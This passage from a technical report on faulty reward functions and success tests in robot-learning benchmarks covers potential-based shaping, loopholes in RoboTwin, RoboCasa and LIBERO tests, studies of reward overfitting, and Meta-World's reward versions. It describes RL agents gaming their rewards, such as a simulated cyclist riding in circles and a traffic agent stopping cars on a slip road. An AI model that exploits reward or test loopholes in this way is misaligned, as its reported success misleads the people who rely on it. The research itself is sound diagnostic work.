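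A stage reward that suits one task can cause problems in another. In BEHAVIOR, a suite of household tasks, *grasp_reward* gives a positive reward while the robot is holding a specified object. It also includes a term for distance to the object and subtracts penalties for collisions and large movements. This suits a task that only requires grasping. If the same reward were used for the first stage of a longer task that ended at success, the robot could earn more by continuing to hold the object than by using it.

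### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* how to reward intermediate progress without changing which policy is best. In lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) describes a case from 1998 in which rewarding progress went wrong. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and losing nothing on the rest.

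Their solution is the safe form of shaping introduced at the start, which uses a potential Φ and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′.

The proof takes a few lines. Let Q(s, a) be the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where R is the original reward and the maximum is over the next action a′. Now define Q̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides and rearranging gives

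Q̂(s, a) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)].

This is the same equation for a task whose reward is R + F, so Q̂ gives the optimal values of the shaped task. In each state, Q̂ differs from Q by the same amount for every action, so the best action is the same in both tasks.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also contains a converse result that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive constant, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

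For the brick task, we can keep a reward of 1 for stacking, end the episode there, and use the old stage rewards as potentials. The hovering arm then has Φ = 0.45. We set the potential to 0 after the episode ends, because no later step could cancel a nonzero value. Each step of hovering earns 0.99 × 0.45 − 0.45 = −0.0045, while stacking the brick earns 1 − 0.45 = 0.55.

| Reward function (returns discounted with γ = 0.99) | Hover until time runs out | Place the brick at once |
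|---|---|---|
| Stage rewards, episode ends at success | 31.5 | 1 |
| Stage rewards, episode continues after success | 31.5 | 70.1 |
| Reward for success only, episode ends | 0 | 1 |
| Reward for success plus shaping, episode ends | −0.32 | 0.55 |

With shaping, finishing again earns more than hovering. The gap is 0.87 instead of 1 because the time limit cuts the sum of rewards short. If the program handles the time limit correctly, hovering is worth −0.45 and the gap is exactly 1, as it is without shaping.

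Few manipulation tasks use this form. BEHAVIOR's grasping reward and FetchReach's dense reward both score the robot's current state, not the change from the previous state. One practical obstacle is that the formula includes the discount factor, which benchmark users choose for themselves. *Learning Manipulation under Physics Constraints with Visual Perception* (2019), a study of block stacking, cites Ng and colleagues and rewards the change in how much of the target structure the blocks cover, but omits the discount factor. For an agent that discounts, such rewards don't cancel exactly. With γ = 0.99, an agent that gains 0.2 now and loses it 50 steps later has a net discounted gain of 0.2 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) ≈ 0.08, and it can repeat the cycle.

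Shaping may also help less than designers want. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for algorithms that store a table of Q-values, shaping has the same effect as adding Φ to the initial estimates. It gives the agent a head start, but a badly chosen potential can slow learning. As Klassen notes, the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state, but a designer who knew that would already have solved most of the task. Ordinary stage rewards are easier to write and give the arm a clear signal at every step, and their faults appear only if an agent learns to exploit them.

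### Goals already met at the start

A success test can pass before the robot has done anything. In FetchReach, the gripper succeeds when it is within 5 cm of the target, according to the Farama Foundation's *Reach* page. The task picks the target at random from a cube that extends 15 cm in each direction from the gripper's starting position. A sphere with a radius of 5 cm fills 1.9% of that cube, so an arm that never moved would succeed in about 2% of attempts. This matters little if a trained arm scores close to 100%, but it matters when a researcher wants to know whether a weak method has learned anything.

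The 2% figure is based on the gripper's documented starting position. According to the page's version history, version 3 fixed a reset that did not fully restore the task's internal state, and version 4 made the starting position match the documentation.

RoboCasa, a suite of kitchen tasks, had a more serious version of the AntMaze error that let the ant start at its goal. In *Faster and Better?*, the manual audit mentioned earlier, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that in the task ArrangeDrinkware, the counter where the objects started could also be the counter they had to be moved to, so the attempt counted as a success at the first step. When they redrew every scene that started in a successful state, the success rate of π0.5, a widely used robot model, fell from 20% to 0%.

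### Counting a single moment as success

FetchReach episodes always last 50 steps, or two seconds, and the arm is supposed to stay at the target. If a researcher counts success at any step, a gripper that sweeps through the target without stopping will pass. Counting only the last step avoids this, but it fails an arm that holds the target for 49 steps and then drifts away. Many newer benchmarks count an episode as a success as soon as it passes the test.

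LIBERO is a set of tasks for a single robot arm. *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026) describes its success test as a list of conditions, such as "the bowl is on the plate" or "the drawer is open", that must all hold before time runs out. *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), which tests general-purpose AI models on ten LIBERO tasks, ends the attempt as soon as the test passes, so anything that happens afterward doesn't affect the score.

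Song and colleagues constructed a false success in a RoboTwin 2.0 task in which a robot stacks three blocks. The test allows each block to overhang the one below by a small amount, but the overhangs add up. It recorded a leaning stack as a success, and the stack began to fall within 60 milliseconds.

Many of RoboTwin's tests also decide whether the robot has let go of an object by reading the last command sent to the gripper, which takes a moment to carry out. In one task, where the robot has to put an object on a stand, the test passes if the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and the robot has told its grippers to open. The test does not check height. Song and colleagues had the robot hold a computer mouse 21 cm above the stand and tell its grippers to open. The test passed on the next physics step, while the fingers were still closed around the mouse.

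This error is usually less serious than it sounds. Song and colleagues found ten RoboTwin defects in which the test passed while the robot still held the object. When they continued the simulation with the gripper opening, the object ended up in the right place every time. The test therefore passes a robot slightly early if it goes on to let go, and wrongly only if it stops while still holding the object. Checking the gripper command can also make the test too strict. The gripper counts as open only if the command is above 0.8, so a robot whose last command was 0.7 failed even though it had put a cup on its coaster and moved away.

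Song and colleagues repaired the tests to measure whether the fingers are pressing on the object and to count a success only after the conditions have held for one second. To make sure the new tests weren't too strict, they ran them on 1,233 attempts by scripted experts, and every attempt passed.

### Conditions that a nudge can satisfy

Most success tests check only where objects end up. In RoboTwin's Put Bottles Dustbin, the instruction is to pick up a bottle and drop it into a bin. Chen and colleagues recorded a robot knocking the bottle off the table without ever grasping it. The bottle rolled into the region that the test checks, and the attempt passed.

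They repaired the test by requiring the gripper to have been directly above the bin during the 250 milliseconds before the bottle entered. They chose this interval after measuring how long a bottle takes to fall into the bin from near the edge of the table. The standard model's score stayed at 24%, while the scores of three faster versions fell from between 26% and 28% to 22%.

The Select Drink task in the benchmark VLABench had a similar loophole. The drink only had to leave the refrigerator, so a robot passed even if it dropped the carton on the way out. When Chen and colleagues required a controlled removal, the standard model's score fell from 35% to 31%, and one faster version's score fell from 19% to 9%.

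Song and colleagues traced many of the defects in RoboCasa365, a newer version of RoboCasa, to code that several tasks share. This code checks only whether two objects touch and how far apart they are horizontally. A straw lying across the rim of a cup therefore counts as inside the cup, and a piece of fruit next to an overturned colander counts as in the colander. Of the 18 defects in this benchmark, 17 gave credit for unfinished work.

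A test can also pass when the robot touches nothing. In three RoboTwin tasks, in which the robot presses a bell, an alarm clock or a stapler, the test relies on contact points that the simulator reports across an air gap of up to 2 cm. A robot that stopped just above the bell could therefore pass. With a repaired test, the success rate on the bell task fell from 95% to 20% for the model X-VLA and to zero for π0.5, while LingBot-VA kept all its successes.

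The choice between reasonable success thresholds can change which method scores higher. In Scan Object, a robot has to line up a scanner with an object. Chen and colleagues varied only the sideways error that the success test allows. At 25 mm, the standard model scored 31% and a faster version scored 36%. At 50 mm, the standard model scored 58% and the faster version 50%. The instruction doesn't specify a tolerance, so neither threshold is the correct one. Benchmarks could report scores at several thresholds to show when a ranking depends on the choice.

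### Requirements that the instruction leaves out

Some tests reject attempts that satisfy the instruction. In RoboTwin's Place Shoe task, the instruction is to put a shoe on a mat, but the test also requires the toe to point in a particular direction. In another task, π0.5 put a stapler on a mat and failed because the stapler was turned by 5 degrees. In RoboDojo, a benchmark for both simulated and real robots, Song and colleagues found a test that rejected the digit 8 after a half turn, although it looks the same upside down. Nine of the 12 defects there were tests that rejected attempts satisfying the instruction.

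Not all of these are clearly errors in the success test. The scripted demonstrations for Place Shoe also point the toe in the required direction, which suggests that the designer intended this and forgot to include it in the instruction. Handover Block is a clearer example, because one of its instructions tells the robot only to grab a red block with its left arm, while the test requires the robot to pass the block to its right arm and place it on a pad. Chen and colleagues changed the test to check only what is in the instruction, and the standard model's score rose from 18% to 29%. But the task is called Handover Block, and a robot can now pass some attempts without handing anything over. Rewriting the instruction instead would have kept the handover in the task.

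Both audits judge a test mainly against the instruction. That is reasonable for robots that are instructed in words, but this report defines a specification error by what the designer intended. In some of the 21 cases where Song and colleagues found that a test rejected correct work, the fault may therefore be in the instruction rather than the test. The robot's score is misleading either way, but a faulty instruction has to be reworded, while a faulty test has to be changed.

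A model trained on demonstrations can learn an unstated requirement, such as the shoe's direction, by imitation, but a system that works only from the instruction has no way to learn it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of OpenRUA's failures. In OpenRUA, a language model writes programs that control a robot. About a quarter of its failed attempts involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it.

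In LIBERO-PRO, a variant of LIBERO with altered tasks, the program took the instruction from an old file name, so the robot was told to turn the stove on while the test required it to be off. On one group of altered tasks, the standard model scored 0.4% before Chen and colleagues' repairs and 53.2% after them. LIBERO-PRO is meant to show whether models have merely memorised their training tasks, so a reader could easily have taken the 0.4% as evidence of memorisation, when the robot had often been given the wrong instruction.

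### How far the repairs changed the results

Chen and colleagues report that repairs can reverse rankings, while Song and colleagues found every ranking unchanged, but the two audits compared different things. Song and colleagues ranked separate models by their average over many tasks, where the gaps were often large. Chen and colleagues compared one model with faster approximations of itself, task by task, and these scores were already close before the repairs.

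Some of the reversals are too small to mean much. In the group of LIBERO-PRO tasks where the success rate rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, the standard model moved from joint last to first. Scores in this group change in steps of 0.2 points, which suggests 500 attempts per method. If so, the standard model was one success behind the leaders before the repair and two ahead of the runner-up afterwards.

The pattern on RoboTwin is more persuasive. Chen and colleagues repaired the instructions or tests of seven tasks, and on all seven, one of the faster versions scored highest before the repair and the standard model scored highest afterwards. However, they began their search with tasks on which a faster version did suspiciously well. Some of those leads would have been due to luck and would probably have shrunk in any new set of attempts.

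Song and colleagues found the largest change for a model called VPP on RoboDojo, where 10 of 110 verdicts (9.1%) changed. They ran only 11 RoboDojo tasks, ten times each, and all 11 had known defects, so the share for the whole benchmark would be smaller. On RoboTwin, where they ran all 50 tasks, between 3.1% and 5.6% of each model's verdicts changed.

In RoboTwin, the number of defects of each kind was a poor guide to how many verdicts they changed. About half of the 31 defects came from reading an indirect signal such as the gripper command, but only 15 of the 205 verdicts that changed across five models were successes gained from a commanded grasp. The three pressing tasks accounted for 92 of the changed verdicts, and successes that did not last accounted for another 50.

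These models learned largely from demonstrations and did not train against the success tests, so they came across the loopholes by accident. A reinforcement learning agent rewarded by the same tests would be rewarded for exploiting them. An arm trained to ring the bell, for example, would earn nothing more by covering the last 2 cm. The audits may therefore understate the harm these tests could do as reward functions.

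Physics faults sometimes mattered more than faults in the tests. RoboTwin gives a hammer a mass of 1 gram. When Chen and colleagues raised this to 600 grams, scores on the hammering task fell from 79–87% to 19–27%. RoboCasa and RoboTwin 2.0 also did relatively well when Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, checked five benchmarks for problems such as shortcuts and differences too small to be statistically significant. They failed fewer of these checks than LIBERO and CALVIN, which researchers cite far more often as evidence of progress.

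Song and colleagues' search cost $0.78 and took 18 minutes per task, so a benchmark's maintainers could run it before every release. Song and colleagues have published their repaired tests, and Chen and colleagues have submitted corrections to the benchmarks they audited. Until maintainers adopt these repairs, people who install the benchmarks will still get the original tests.

Maintainers of older suites have also revised their rewards, sometimes with little explanation. In January 2023 the Farama Foundation added a sparse reward to the Adroit tasks, in which a robot hand manipulates objects. Four months later its release notes listed a change called "Resparsify adroit hand envs", which suggests that the reward had not been properly sparse. The notes contain no description of what the reward had computed before the change.

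The same release changed FrankaKitchen, in which an arm carries out a series of kitchen tasks. The maintainers restored the original robot model and controls, and removed two goals that were not in the original benchmark. According to the notes, the task was called FrankaKitchen-v1 both before and after the change, so scores under that name may come from two different tasks. In September 2023 the maintainers also corrected wrong values in the list of tasks the arm still had to complete. A researcher who used that list to count finished tasks would have reported the wrong number, even if the reward was correct.

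## How expert designers arrive at faulty rewards

Changelogs and issue trackers describe faulty rewards but rarely explain how designers came to write them. Most research on that question comes from outside robotics benchmarks: a survey of practitioners, an experiment with a toy problem, and a review of published rewards for self-driving cars.

### Design by trial and error

*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 practitioners who had designed a reward function in the past year. Half had most recently worked on a robotics task. Twenty-two (92%) had refined their latest reward by trial and error, repeatedly training an agent, looking at the result and changing the reward. Fifteen had started from a reward function someone else had written, so old faults can pass into new tasks.

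Thirteen practitioners had changed a reward because the agent stopped improving too early, and seven because the agent had exploited a loophole. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, an earlier review by Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), found that researchers who train simulated cars also design rewards by trial and error. They had done so for all eight papers for which they explained their process.

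If a designer tests each reward with one algorithm and one set of training settings, and stops when the behaviour looks right, the final reward may suit that algorithm and few others.

### Hungry Thirsty and its 5,196 rewards

To measure how far a reward's success depends on the algorithm, Booth and colleagues needed a task small enough to train thousands of agents. They used Hungry Thirsty, a gridworld in which an agent moves between the squares of a small board. Food lies in one corner and water in another, and walls block some of the moves. Every episode lasts 200 steps. At each step the agent moves, eats or drinks, under three rules:

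- the agent is hungry unless it ate on the previous step;
- it can eat only at the food, and only when it isn't thirsty;
- it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water.

The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. A good agent eats until it becomes thirsty, walks to the water, drinks and walks back.

A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one each for "hungry and thirsty", "hungry only", "thirsty only" and "neither", in that order. The reward [0, 0, 1, 1] reproduces the task metric exactly. Booth and colleagues picked each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and discarded combinations that plainly favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten agents on each with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a table of value estimates, and counted the non-hungry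 steps over 2,000 training episodes. They then repeated the experiment with different discount factors and different learning rates (how far each new experience moves the estimates).

The ranking of the 5,196 rewards depended largely on the discount factor and learning rate. Booth and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, so the two rankings agreed on about 53.5% of pairs, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Tau ranged from 0.04 to 0.12 in the other comparisons of discount factors and learning rates.

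They also compared Q-learning with three neural-network algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN) on 107 human-written rewards. The rank correlation (tau) was 0.25 between PPO and A2C and between −0.08 and 0.13 for the other pairs. Over ten runs, one reward averaged 232,055 non-hungry steps with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the difference was real but chance had exaggerated it. Chance variation in the other ten-run averages will also have lowered the correlations.

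The count covers all of training, so rewards that agents learn from quickly score well. Two rewards with the same best policy can therefore have very different scores. Both [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] and [−1, −1, 0.1, 0.1] depend only on hunger, and since every episode has the same length, both rank all policies exactly as the task metric does. With γ = 0.99, agents trained on them averaged about 98,000 and 18,000 non-hungry steps, respectively. This may be because an agent that loses 1 at every step has a long-run value of −1 / (1 − 0.99) = −100, and estimates that start near zero take a long time to fall that far. With γ = 0.5 the value is only −2, and the second reward was among the three best at that setting. The low correlations are therefore strong evidence that learning speed depends on the pairing of reward and algorithm, but they do not show that most of these rewards specified the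 wrong task.

### The definition of reward overfitting

Booth and colleagues adapt their definition from supervised learning, where a model overfits if it does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. Here the reward function takes the place of the model. A "learning context" is an algorithm together with its settings and the task. A reward r₁ is overfit to a set of contexts D₁, drawn from a wider range D, if there is another reward r₂ for which

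E[M | r₁, D₁] > E[M | r₂, D₁] and E[M | r₁, D] < E[M | r₂, D].

M is the task metric, and E[M | r, D] is its average for agents trained on the reward function r in the contexts D. Agents trained on r₁ have a higher average M than agents trained on r₂ in the contexts where the designer tried r₁, but a lower one across the wider range.

The table of published scores, for example, gives the average number of non-hungry steps over 1,000 runs, with D taken to be just the two learning rates.

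| Reward | Learning rate 0.25 | Learning rate 0.05 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5] | 53,800 | 98,100 | 75,900 |
| [−0.1, −0.1, 1, 0.05] | 76,700 | 87,400 | 82,000 |

The first reward ranks policies perfectly but is overfit to a learning rate of 0.05. A reward can therefore be overfit without having specification errors, and vice versa. Which reward is better also depends on D. If nobody would ever use a learning rate of 0.25, the first reward is better. Benchmark designers seldom write down the range of algorithms their reward should suit.

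Overfitting a reward to one algorithm matters most when researchers compare algorithms. Suppose a team tunes a reward while its algorithm includes a new component, then removes the component and sees the score drop. The component may be useful, or the reward may suit only the version the team used for tuning.

### Thirty experts and one hour

Booth and colleagues then watched 30 people design rewards for the same gridworld. Each had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a course that covered it in depth. Seventeen were doctoral students, seven were advanced undergraduates, and one had a doctorate. They had about an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. They knew that the position of the food and water would change each time they trained an agent.

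Any of the available algorithms could learn from the plain task metric. Yet 97% of participants added shaping, and they tried an average of 4.1 reward functions.

Booth and colleagues tested whether each reward specified the right task by computing its best policy directly, without a learning algorithm, and counting that policy's non-hungry steps. Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were closest together, but only 14 did when they were farthest apart. The other 16 (53%) failed to encode the task, because their best policies did worse than the best policy for the plain metric. The calculation used each participant's own discount factor, so a poor choice there may explain some of the failures.

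Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easiest layout, 15 (68%) were counted as overfitting. One participant tried a reward that gave 138,092 non-hungry steps with DDQN, then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which gave 1,031.

This 68% comes from a lenient test. A participant counted as overfitting if any earlier reward beat the final one by 20,000 steps with at least one of three standard algorithms. That margin averages only four steps per episode over 5,000 training episodes. The formal definition also requires the final reward to work better with the participant's own algorithm and settings, which the test did not check. When Booth and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms instead, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had passed over a clearly better reward.

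### Scoring each state by itself

The participants spoke aloud as they worked, and 83% of them described weighing how good each state was. One said it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, and gave that state a reward of 1. Being only hungry seemed better to this participant than being only thirsty, so they gave those states 0.3 and −0.35, and gave −1 to being both. Each reward is sensible by itself, but an agent that maximises their sum will stand at the water and drink forever.

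A simplified version shows why. Suppose the food is five steps from the water and thirst returns exactly ten steps after a drink. A good agent repeats a 16-step cycle: five steps walking to the food, five eating, five walking back thirsty and one drinking. An agent could instead drink at every step and never eat.

| Behaviour over 16 steps | Non-hungry steps | Return if "hungry only" earns 0.3 | Return if "hungry only" earns −0.1 |
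|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, eat, walk back, drink | 5 | 6 × 0.3 + 5 − 5 = 1.8 | 6 × −0.1 + 5 − 5 = −0.6 |
| Drink at every step | 0 | 16 × 0.3 = 4.8 | 16 × −0.1 = −1.6 |

Changing 0.3 to −0.1 keeps the ranking of the four states the same but reverses the ranking of the two behaviours. A designer therefore can't get the policy right just by ranking states correctly. The sizes of the scores and how long the agent can stay in each state also matter. Only 30% of participants mentioned anything of this kind. One of them rejected a positive score for being hungry but not thirsty because the agent would stay at the water collecting it instead of looking for food.

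Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give an even shorter example. A car earns 1 for each step of progress and loses 1 if it crashes. A car that makes four steps of progress and then crashes scores 3, which is more than the 0 it would get for staying parked.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes general conditions under which even a slight reward for a useful intermediate step can cause serious harm. The agent can't visit the truly rewarding states often, but it can often visit states that are valuable for what they lead to and achieve very little by themselves. Water in Hungry Thirsty fits this description. So does holding a brick above its place in a stacking task that ends at success, since the arm can finish only once but can hover indefinitely.

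### From a gridworld to robotics benchmarks

In a gridworld such as Hungry Thirsty, researchers can calculate the best policy for any reward. This lets them check whether a failure comes from a reward that specifies the wrong task or an algorithm that didn't learn the right one. They can rarely do this with a simulated humanoid, so Hungry Thirsty is a good environment for showing that trained people write faulty rewards and for studying how they do it.

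The percentages do not apply to benchmark designers. Designers have weeks or months to write a reward, and many are more experienced than the participants were. But their rewards have more terms, and they can't check them against a computed best policy, so their error rate could be higher or lower than the participants'.

Several kinds of recorded error could not have occurred in the experiment. Every episode lasted 200 steps, so participants could not make mistakes with survival bonuses or terminations. They chose only four numbers, which the program applied correctly, so computation errors such as Ant's missing contact cost were impossible. The study is most relevant to staged rewards and locomotion formulas, where designers also have to score intermediate states and combine the scores.

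### Stronger agents and old errors

A reward that passed its designer's tests may fail later without a change to the code. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* by deliberately writing faulty rewards and training agents of different abilities on them. They distinguish three kinds of fault, shown here with examples from their traffic simulation and comparable cases from robotics.

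| Kind | Traffic example | Robotics case |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting: the right quantities with the wrong weights | too small a penalty for changing lanes | the ligament penalty in the 2017 running contest |
| Ontological: a different quantity stands in for the intended one | average speed instead of commute time | the height of a brick's underside instead of whether the arm has lifted it |
| Scope: the right quantity over too narrow a range | speed measured only near a junction | a success test that looks at a single moment |

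In the traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. Its reward was the average speed of all cars, while the true aim was short journeys. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road instead of merging. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway didn't slow down, but the stopped cars never completed their journeys.

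Pan and colleagues tested nine faulty rewards in four simulations: traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. With five of the rewards, larger networks earned more of the faulty reward but did worse on the true objective. This did not happen with the other four. In four of the five harmful cases, the true score fell suddenly at a certain network size, so the drop was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

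A stronger agent also makes a reward error worse in robotics benchmarks if the reward ranks an unwanted behaviour above the intended one, although none of the simulations was a robotics benchmark.

### Rewards tuned for PPO

The clearest sign of reward overfitting in a real robotics suite comes from *FastTD3* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025). Seo and colleagues trained G1, a humanoid robot, to walk in MuJoCo Playground using both PPO, which learns only from fresh data, and FastTD3, which reuses stored experience. With the suite's own reward, PPO produced a natural gait, but FastTD3 produced abrupt arm movements that would have made the policy unusable on a real robot.

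Seo and colleagues then strengthened the penalty terms until FastTD3 walked smoothly. When they trained PPO on the new reward, it learned slowly and the robot walked too slowly to be useful. They suggest that designers usually tune existing rewards for PPO. This is plausible because *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes PPO as the standard algorithm for training policies in simulation and moving them to real robots.

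The evidence is a visual comparison of gaits on one robot, and another possible explanation is that FastTD3 may have been the better optimiser. If its jerky gait earned more of the original reward than PPO's natural one, the penalties were too weak from the start, and PPO had not exploited the weakness. That would be a specification error of the kind Pan and colleagues studied. If the jerky gait earned less, the original reward ranked the gaits correctly, and the problem was in how FastTD3 learned from it. Comparing the returns of the two gaits under the original reward would show which explanation is correct.

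Seo and colleagues used the PPO-tuned reward for their other simulated comparisons in the suite. FastTD3 still trained faster than PPO, so any bias in the reward worked against their conclusion. But the learning curves show only return, so readers would not have known about the arm movements from them.

Two other papers also suggest that how well a reward works depends on the training algorithm. *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* (2024) tuned training settings and reward weights together on tasks that included versions of Ant and Humanoid. It found complex dependencies between the settings and the weights in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. In *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025), non-experts wrote rewards for simulated robots. PPO often failed with these rewards, so a designer who tested them only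 with PPO would have discarded many of them. The paper's own method, HEPO, used them to match the performance achieved with experts' rewards.

### Sanity checks from autonomous driving

Knox and colleagues looked for faults that a designer can find without training an agent. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the returns for a car that drives well but crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash a higher return, although one of the seven was for a racing game, where crashes matter less. Knox's slides reproduce one of the seven, published by Min and colleagues in 2019. It gives up to 1 per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed offset a crash.

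A finer check asks how much risk a reward tolerates. Let p be the share of trips that succeed. The reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash),

where G is the return. With returns of 0, 10 and −50, p is 5/6, so the reward favours any car that crashes on fewer than one trip in six. By this measure, none of the nine rewards required a car to be safer than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. The strictest would approve a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often.

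The same formula applies to the Humanoid returns calculated earlier. These were about 5,000 for standing still, 6,250 for walking at 1 metre per second and 625 for falling after 100 steps, so walking is worth trying only if it succeeds on more than 78% of attempts. A designer who had worked out that figure might have chosen a smaller survival bonus.

Designers can object that a large penalty for failure teaches an untrained agent to do nothing. This happened in the 2017 running contest, when a penalty for falling produced an extremely cautious agent. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true penalty first, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it to the true value as the agent improves.

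They list eight checks. A reward that fails any of the first four is faulty, while failing any of the other four is a warning. The table pairs each check with a robotics problem it could have revealed.

| Check | Robotics problem |
|---|---|
| Shaping without a safety guarantee | stage rewards that make hovering worth more than finishing |
| Reward and people disagree about which behaviour is better | AntMaze episodes that earned zero whether or not the ant reached its goal |
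| Wrong tolerance for risk | Humanoid's large reward for standing still |
| Loopholes that an agent can learn | the flipped brick |
| Missing outcomes | gait in HalfCheetah and HumanoidBench |
| Two terms that measure the same outcome | no case among the errors described so far |
| Tuning by trial and error | MuJoCo Playground penalties that suit PPO |
| Incomplete description of the task | papers that name Ant-v2 but not the physics engine |

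Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used shaping. Knox and colleagues studied ten papers closely, including eight of these thirteen, and none of the eight separated the shaping terms from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. Booth and colleagues recommend defining one reward to state the task and another to help the algorithm learn. Researchers could then tune the learning reward freely and use the task reward to compare algorithms.

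A designer who applied these checks to the formula on paper would miss computation errors. Comparing behaviours finds them only if the designer runs the actual code and picks a pair that exposes the error. To find the missing contact cost, the designer would have to record an ant that lands hard and one that lands softly, with everything else equal, and notice that both receive the same reward.

### Measuring agreement with a human ranking

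Comparing pairs of behaviours gives a list of agreements and disagreements. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such a list into a single score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some recorded behaviours, the designer calculates their returns, and the coefficient is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs in the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

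In the earlier driving example, the returns were 10, 0 and −50. A car that succeeds on 90% of trips and crashes on the rest has an average return of 4, so the reward ranks it above the parked car, but most people would rather leave the car parked. With this car added, the reward ranks five of the six possible pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The coefficient needs only human preferences, whereas earlier measures needed a known correct reward for comparison or gave only a yes-or-no result. Safe potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if all the behaviours start from the same conditions and run indefinitely.

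Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. They picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. The "expert" ranking came from the task metric itself, so it was free of the mistakes a real expert might make.

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, harder test, in which eleven practitioners tuned the eight reward weights of Lunar Lander from scratch. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts if the designer had seen the coefficient, and in 20% otherwise. The group without it had only five members, and its average and standard error match what would result if one member's agents always landed on the pad and the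 other four members' agents never did. The benefit is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Tuning also remained slow, at 44 adjustments per person with the coefficient and 50 without, so Muslimani, Du and colleagues also trained a reward model to maximise an approximation of the coefficient directly.

For a robotics benchmark, the result would depend on which behaviours the maintainers recorded. In Hungry Thirsty, 12 well-chosen recordings gave nearly the same scores as 1,200, but a humanoid can go wrong in many more ways than an agent on a grid. The coefficient would also miss small errors. Ant's missing contact cost is worth at most 39 points per episode, so it could change the order of two recordings only if their returns were within 39 points of each other.

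Pan and colleagues tried to catch faults after training instead, by measuring how far an agent's actions depart from those of a trusted, weaker agent. Each of their detectors did little better than chance on at least one test problem.

Researchers cannot use the coefficient to find an error in a benchmark's reward if they treat that reward as the correct answer. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) treats the official rewards this way when it scores learned rewards on walker, cheetah and humanoid tasks. Its method scores 0.60 on the cheetah task, against 0.88 for an older method. If the official cheetah reward measures only speed, a learned reward that preferred upright running to sliding would score lower because of that preference.

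## Changed reward functions and the ranking of algorithms in Meta-World

Meta-World is a set of 50 manipulation tasks for a simulated robot arm. By 2021 its developers had overwritten the original reward functions, now called V1, with a new set called V2. Researchers kept citing scores from both, which broke the usual assumption that all agents compared on a benchmark trained on the same reward function.

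Meta-World papers report success rates, where success usually means that an object ended up within a few centimetres of its goal. Readers could not tell from these rates alone which reward function an agent had been trained on.

In multi-task learning on Meta-World, one policy learns 10 tasks (MT10) or all 50 (MT50) together and receives a label for the current task. In meta-learning, an agent trains on 10 tasks (ML10) or 45 (ML45) and then has a few episodes to adapt to five new ones.

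### One reward cut down to fit 50 tasks

McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, give the history of both versions. Their group includes three of the benchmark's original designers, so this is an unusually direct account of what the designers intended. The V1 rewards began as a single reward for picking up an object and placing it on the far side of a wall. It guided the arm through six steps:

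1. Open the gripper and move it above the object.
2. Lower the gripper.
3. Close the gripper once it is near enough, and remember that this has happened.
4. Rise high enough to clear any wall.
5. Move above the goal.
6. Lower the gripper to the goal.

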